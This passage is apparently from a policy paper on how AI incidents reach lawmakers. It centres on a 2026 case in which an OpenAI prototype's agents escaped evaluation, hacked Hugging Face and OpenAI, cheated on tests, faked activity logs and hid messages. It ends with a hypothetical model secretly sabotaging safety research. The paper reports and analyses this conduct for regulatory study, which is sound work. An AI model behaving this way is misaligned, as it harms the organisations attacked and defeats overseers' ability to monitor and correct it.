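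The Grok images and the chatbots' messages to teenagers came from products the public was using, but OpenAI (2026) described the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Customers could not have come across the prototype's faults, so the public could learn of them only from OpenAI or from someone the prototype harmed.

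### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June alert comes from the company's longer technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees a model using the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
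| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue | Some OpenAI staff |
| 5–8 July | The security team repairs a system that the models had disrupted, and evaluations resume | OpenAI's security team |
| 10–13 July | The models enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which does not know whose models they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, which does not know the source |
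| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects it to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, except for the details OpenAI redacted |

From late May until early July, this was close to a contained incident. Several people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem, but nobody permanently stopped the evaluations. The leaders who dealt with the disruption in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May. The company has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Similarly, some people knew of the problem after the valve failure at Davis-Besse, but nobody acted in time.

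Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. It also said that the company did not know which model the attacker had used, and discussed whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards removed or a freely downloadable one. A reader would have pictured a criminal with a powerful tool, so for five days the public knew about the harm but had the wrong idea of its cause.

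According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Neither company could have explained the whole incident alone.

OpenAI's admission that its models breached Hugging Face is weak evidence about what a developer would do when nobody else knows of an incident. By the time OpenAI traced the breach to its own models, Hugging Face had already gone public and called in law enforcement, so staying silent would have been very risky. OpenAI does sometimes volunteer such information, however. The day before the admission, it described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging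 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Facts that only OpenAI could supply

Even after the admission, outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of the facts. At a round table two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach, saying the company was still investigating. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry were pressing the company to say more. OpenAI gave a short presentation at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report three weeks later.

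OpenAI also let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days in total. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR and Redwood Research, 2026), mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July and has much less on the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Such access was unusual for outsiders, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily. On the day the reports came out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) discussed what the company had not disclosed.

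The reports revealed facts that Hugging Face could not have known. The models had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) and that about 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. He called that attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal of the agents, and said they had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests.

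The break-in at OpenAI had no outside victim and on its own would have been a contained incident. The public heard about it because OpenAI was explaining a different part of the same episode. OpenAI's review also found that the models had used accounts on four other online services, and the company said it would tell their owners. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion within days, but a less watchful victim might have missed it and had nothing to announce.

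### The political response

Nobody in government reacted to the warning signs of May and June, apparently because nobody there knew about them. Hugging Face's announcement does not appear to have led legislators to act either, though five days is a short time. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) described a Congress that was already deadlocked over AI and had 33 shared working days left in the year.

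Officials responded quickly to the admission. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the breach "unprecedented and alarming" and told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month.

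Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 10 September. He asked Altman 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

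Most of these officials were asking for facts, which suggests they had few. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Congress could argue about liability straight away because it didn't need Exxon to confirm that there was oil on the beaches.

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing negligence and consumer protection law might already apply, but he preferred a clear statute to years of confusing court cases. A campaign group had already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

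The senators also disagreed about whether strict rules would let China take the lead in AI. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers could not know how common such incidents were, because companies might never report many of them.

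### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's admission led at least one competitor to look for similar failures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its data and found three cases in which its models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026). Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August.

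Anthropic's incidents also had outside victims, but the company found the incidents by reviewing its own records. Presumably nobody outside had traced them to Anthropic, or the company would already have known about them. An outside victim therefore does not guarantee that the public will learn of a failure. The review resembles the search of files after Three Mile Island that uncovered the Davis-Besse warnings.

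An incident can also extend outside a developer without becoming visible. If a model under evaluation sent a false tip to a police website, the police would have the evidence. But it would look like any other junk message, and only the developer could connect it to one of its models.

### Earlier incidents that drew less attention

Digital Spirits argues that little about the OpenAI breach was new, and that officials had ignored several comparable warnings in the previous nine months:

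- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks. This made front pages, but Congress did little more than hold a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
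- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.
- On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described what may be the first ransomware attacker to operate without human help from start to finish.

The essay suggests that the OpenAI breach drew attention because people with authority, in this case the AI companies, stressed that it mattered. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and later a "warning shot". By contrast, Anthropic had reported the Mythos escape in a 244-page technical document, and lesser-known security firms, rather than Anthropic, supplied the details of the Mexican attacks.

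The Mythos escape is the best evidence for this view, because it was the same kind of failure only three months earlier and hardly anyone in politics mentioned it. Congress mostly noticed the model's abilities, which Anthropic had stressed. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* described members starting to pay attention to AI after Anthropic refused to release the model publicly and alerted the government to what it could do.

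The Chinese hacking case fits less well. Anthropic publicised it prominently and newspapers put it on their front pages, but interest still faded within about a month, so authority and good presentation were evidently not enough to sustain it. People could blame human hackers working for a foreign government, so the obvious response was to catch or deter the hackers rather than to regulate Anthropic. The Mexican attacks harmed far more people than the Hugging Face breach, but those people were abroad, like the victims of the *Amoco Cadiz* spill.

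The essay also leaves out the first few days of the OpenAI breach. The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to announce it, rather than the AI company whose failure it was. Hugging Face was well known and had its own evidence, and there was no human attacker between OpenAI and the damage. Digital Spirits accepts in a footnote that the breach was technically more serious than Anthropic's cases. The breach also came after the other AI incidents, which may have had a delayed effect, like the first of the two plane crashes that Kingdon's interviewees mentioned. A witness at Hawley's hearing described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, part of the same Mexican campaign, months after security researchers had published it.

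Authority therefore probably explains part of the difference, but these incidents differed in too many other ways to say how much. If the argument is right, a warning from a credible insider could get attention even without a new accident, as one did in September.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He warned that the race to build models that improve themselves could lead to human extinction.

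Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. According to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, sources familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill.

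The timing suggests that the breach was not the only thing that moved Congress. The seven weeks between OpenAI's admission and the resignation brought letters, requests for information and a House bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after Coxon and other researchers spoke out.

A resignation does no physical harm and reveals no particular failure, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It fits better with Kingdon's broader account, in which a symbol or a personal experience can also push a problem onto the agenda. Coxon's warning suggests that an insider can create political attention without a disaster, a photograph or an injured person. But he made his warning publicly, and nobody knows what effect the same words would have had in a confidential letter to a regulator.

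The breach probably made people more willing to believe him. Researchers had resigned over safety before. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and Congress passed nothing in response. In September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at Hawley's hearing. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who were pressing for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems, wrote that incidents of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Hawley's letter to Altman cited both the breach and the researchers' warnings.

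At the same time, OpenAI was itself lobbying for a law, and on 9 September it emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now". An election was also two months away. The Senate sources were anonymous, and people in a negotiation do not always know or admit what persuaded the others. The safest conclusion is that the resignation set off the Senate talks and that the earlier breach had made them more likely.

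In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73 per cent of respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll took place after both the breach and the resignation, so without answers to the same questions from June and August, it does not show whether either event caused the worry.

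### Why Congress did not act

Congress had several proposals for regulating AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft bill on AI safety on 4 June, six weeks before the breach became public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. By September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill dated from the previous autumn. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had a kill switch bill ready, and Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported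 on 15 September that senators expected none of the bills to advance.

In Kingdon's terms, there was attention and there were proposals, but the political conditions for action were missing. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not "smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would do nothing before leaving for a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone.

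The Senate talks went on for another two weeks. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that the Commerce Committee would not take up a bill before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, citing Punchbowl News, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions against developers.

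If that account is right, the dispute was over how to enforce the law and what the public would be told. The preemption dispute over oil spills was similar in that nearly everyone wanted some law but they could not agree on a central clause. The oil spill bill took almost seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* grounding, so the failure to pass an AI law in ten weeks proves little. On the day the standstill was reported, Cruz also blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

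That day Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording obviously responds to the breach, so the agreement fits the accident better than many of the statutes that followed earlier disasters. But nobody can enforce the agreement, which is only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson, who stood with the executives outside the White House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

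After Three Mile Island, Congress could leave most of the reform to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but no federal agency licenses AI models. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the security of new models, which it outlined to a few companies in August. More than two dozen AI safety advocates then asked it to publish the details, and one group sued to obtain them.

### California's new laws

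By 10 September, California's Governor Newsom had signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Both bills had been before the legislature since early 2025, well over a year before the breach disclosed in July, so the breach cannot be why they were introduced, though it may have made them easier to pass or sign.

SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. LaCasse describes the assessments as covering models that companies release on the market, and the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released. Neither law requires a kill switch, as an earlier Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have. On 18 September, ten days after Coxon's resignation, Newsom followed the two laws with an order, which needed no vote in the legislature.

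### After the November elections

By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the breach or the resignation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Nearly as many supported background checks on all gun buyers in 2013, but the proposal failed in the Senate.

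AI may stay on the agenda longer than most accidents do. Sanders said it had been a major issue in election campaigns across the country. Before the vote, House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. Such a committee could demand records that OpenAI had chosen to redact, but its members would still need to know which incidents to ask about.

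## What AI incident-reporting laws reveal, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report some internal failures to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The other two take effect a year later, so SB 53 was the only one in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

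California's SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose information about the risks. In principle, officials could then learn of a danger before it causes a disaster. Whether they would learn of a contained incident depends on what companies have to report.

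### What a developer must report

All three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The text of the Illinois law, SB 315, which is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists four classes:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this leads to death or injury.
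- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

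Only the deception class covers an incident that has not yet harmed anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little it did not already know from a law limited to mass casualties or massive damage. This objection is fair for the catastrophic class, though a single injury inside a company could easily stay private without a reporting duty.

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

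Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This is the closest SB 53 comes to police-patrol oversight, although the developer does the checking itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law sets no minimum standard for such assessments, companies have a reason to do them less rigorously or skip them.

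### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face breach

In July, soon after OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the definition. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the known financial damage was small, so only the deception class could apply. An incident must meet all three elements of that class.

One requirement was that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena thought the models could also be described as simply using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. Evidence published in late August makes the requirement easier to meet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports METR's finding that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their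 activity logs.

The deception also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a closed environment. As far as outsiders knew, it had not designed the test to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company.

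Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining element, a materially higher catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and stealing test answers falls far short of killing 50 people. One could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that the breach involved both. The law does not define how large an increase has to be to count as material, so a company that would rather not report an incident can easily argue that it doesn't have to.

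At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company is involved in a cyber incident. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the evidence about the faked logs was not yet public, though he may have had private information. Arnold and Llerena had anticipated this problem. A reporting law is supposed to produce the facts about an incident, but under this definition someone needs many of those facts to know whether a report is due.

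The breach might not have come to light any sooner even if SB 53 had covered it. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 19–20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have run until early August, about two weeks after the company told the public. SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, the public learned of the May incident in September, when Reuters tied it to OpenAI.

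Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had argued months earlier that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reporters are unlikely to find a contained incident on their own, so much would depend on employees. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, but New York's law does not.

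### Who receives the information

Knowledge of an incident does not automatically pass between the developer, a regulator, the legislature and the public. The developer may itself be slow to find out, as OpenAI was. The table shows what information the other three receive under the laws.

| Law | Regulator | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | Anonymised annual report from January 2027; individual incident reports if officials pass them on | No right to see the reports |
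| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | Anonymised annual report from January 2028; individual reports if officials pass them on | No right to see the reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports within 72 hours, also to the attorney general; summaries of internal-use risk | Anonymised annual report from January 2029; individual incident reports if officials pass them on | No right to see the reports, but a redacted yearly audit of each large developer |
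| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Incident reports to the European AI Office, with deadlines that depend on severity | No automatic report | No automatic report |

According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay its report until it is certain. Illinois uses almost the same test.

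All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so journalists who request them can expect a refusal. California and Illinois let officials share incident reports with legislators, the governor or the federal government, but neither law mentions sharing the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York's regulator can share both. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions puzzling, because information relevant to national security will probably first appear during internal use. If a Californian developer mentioned a contained incident only in one of these summaries, Cal OES would probably not pass the news on.

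The annual reports will give legislators totals and general descriptions, without company names. Legislators might learn from them that a type of failure is becoming more common, which Kingdon would have called an indicator, but not whom to call as a witness. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 had the attorney general publish the summary. The final law has Cal OES send it to the legislature and the governor. The public will probably get to read it anyway, since the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to each year's report. The report covers only critical safety incidents, so it is unlikely to include a breach that Cal OES considers below the threshold.

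Illinois's law comes closest to sending in an outside inspector. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, including its procedures for internal use and for responding to incidents. An auditor could come across a contained incident this way, but the law does not tell auditors to search for one. California's legislators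 removed yearly audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents.

According to CSIS, the EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including disruption of infrastructure and violations of rights. A cyberattack that injures nobody is therefore more likely to count as a serious incident under the EU's rules. Reports go to the European AI Office, and the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other governments under confidentiality agreements, according to Arnold and Llerena. American officials might therefore learn about a failure inside an American company from the EU.

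### Confidential reports and public ones

A regulator that receives a confidential report can question the developer's engineers, alert the police, or warn other companies that use the same faulty software. In New York, the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A series of confidential reports could in theory lead that office to tighten its requirements without any public alarm.

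SB 53 gives Cal OES nothing like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority to order changes at a reactor. Only legislators could give it new powers, and they may have seen only an anonymised total. Even a strong regulator may do too little with a private warning, as the nuclear commission did after Davis-Besse. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI. His investigation followed the public disclosures, since SB 53 had not required a report.

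There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing the details of such a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Reports may also contain trade secrets. The most serious concern is that a company that expects every report to become a headline has a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly, or not to look too hard for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports so that nobody is punished for finding a problem.

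They also want much of the discussion to happen in public. In the days after OpenAI's admission, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the published facts and asked questions that helped explain the breach. The admission also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A report seen only by Cal OES could not have prompted that search unless the agency had chosen to warn Anthropic. KQED compares such incidents to data breaches, which California requires hacked companies to disclose. A developer has no equivalent duty to tell the public when its model does the hacking.

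Secrecy is most justified for technical details and during the first few weeks after an incident. Once the flaw has been repaired, there is much less reason to conceal the fact that an incident occurred. Arnold and Llerena propose giving officials a brief initial notice and a fuller report later, and a law could inform the public in similar stages. The state laws instead exempt the reports from disclosure with no time limit.

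### Proposed changes

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the state's first attempt at an AI safety law, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until after he signed it.

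OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition, but the same models' break-in at OpenAI would not, because OpenAI is not a third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security controls, but a developer could adopt those without telling anyone about a particular failure.

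California's legislative session ended ten days later, and the amendment does not appear to have passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) names SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on independent verification, among the session's most discussed. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that, among other things, California still needed to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

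The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would go further on near misses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, without mentioning death or injury. On that wording, a developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if it harmed nobody. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and to any state attorney general who asked to receive them. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to send each order to Congress.

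In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the bill, said the OpenAI breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would require companies to publish redacted audits, but its summary mentions no such duty for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, describes the reporting channel as confidential and criticises the bill for inviting anyone to report an incident without protecting employees who do. The bill would override the incident-reporting rules in all three state laws, so its gaps would matter nationwide.

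LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Congress had not passed either version by early December.

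## What an incident confined to a developer would lack

The Hugging Face breach became public because OpenAI's models attacked another company. Suppose instead that a failure stayed within the developer's own computers. A company uses an unreleased model to run much of its AI research. Over several weeks, the model alters code and data so that some safety experiments fail, and it hides the changes. An engineer notices that the results don't repeat, a small team finds the altered files, and the company shuts the model down. The company loses a few weeks of work. No customer used the model, and it never accessed an outside system.

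The example is fictional but plausible, since the agents in the July breach also tried to hide what they had done. A safety researcher might find the sabotage more alarming than the breach, because the model was working against research meant to keep AI under control.

### The sabotage compared with four real cases

| Case | Victims outside the firm | Evidence outsiders can obtain | Images or a simple story | Named culprit | Public and officials learn together | Organised groups | Ready proposal |
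|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Patients and their children, mostly abroad | Injured children; doctors' case histories | Photographs; a reviewer who resisted | Grünenthal and Merrell | No, the FDA knew months earlier | Kefauver's staff and allies | Kefauver's bill |
| Three Mile Island | Probably no injuries, but a mass evacuation | Radiation readings; official inquiries | Little to see; fear of a meltdown | Metropolitan Edison | Nearly | For and against nuclear power | No major bill, but a regulator with strong powers |
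| *Exxon Valdez* | Fishing communities; wildlife | Oil on the beaches | Oiled birds; a captain accused of drinking | Exxon and the captain | Yes, roughly | States and environmental groups | A bill introduced eight days earlier |
| Hugging Face breach | One company | Hugging Face's own records; the rest from OpenAI | No pictures; an AI that escaped | OpenAI, after five days | Yes, roughly, once each company announced it | AI safety groups; Hugging Face | Several bills |
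| Contained sabotage | None | None, unless an insider or the company provides it | None | None in public | No | AI safety groups, which don't know of it | The same bills |

Organised groups and ready proposals exist before an event, so the sabotage would not lack them. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the draft of the House "kill switch" bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced the bill ten days later. Moran had already introduced a bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). If the models had stayed inside OpenAI, Lieu and Moran would have had the same bills but no breach to cite.

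The breach also gave supporters of reporting rules a new ally in Hugging Face's leadership, which backed a standard method of reporting incidents (Defense One, 2026). It gave them a story that was easy to tell, too. One obvious reason the breach attracted attention, according to Digital Spirits, is that it sounded like science fiction coming true.

The number of filled cells would not predict which events lead to laws. Three Mile Island led to large reforms despite weak entries for victims and images, while the *Amoco Cadiz* spill would fill most of the columns but led to no comprehensive law. But the sabotage lacks everything in the first five columns, and these gaps reinforce one another. Without a victim, nobody outside the developer has a reason to look for the evidence that reporters need to name a culprit.

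### Following the sabotage towards a law

Discovery is usually the first step from event to law. Here the company's own staff discover the sabotage, and the company decides whether to tell anyone else. California might require a report if the model's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the company would make that judgement first, and the state would keep the report confidential. If the company decides that the sabotage does not qualify, the process stops before any journalist hears of it.

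The engineers might still work out the cause, and they would have better evidence than outsiders usually do. But they work for the company at fault, which could accept a convenient explanation such as an ordinary software bug. Unlike the dead sheep in Utah, which independent scientists could examine, the altered files would be available only to the company.

Campaign groups would keep promoting their bills with other examples. A committee could hold a hearing on AI, but its members would not know which company to question. Senator Hawley was able to send OpenAI 16 questions about the breach because he knew it had happened. Congress might pass a strong law that year in response to something else. The sabotage could contribute to the law only indirectly, for example if it frightened the company's executives into lobbying for regulation.

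A contained incident might also come to light later, as the Davis-Besse warnings did after Three Mile Island. It can then add to the case for a law years afterwards, if the company kept the evidence and a visible accident gives somebody a reason to look for it.

### Changing one fact at a time

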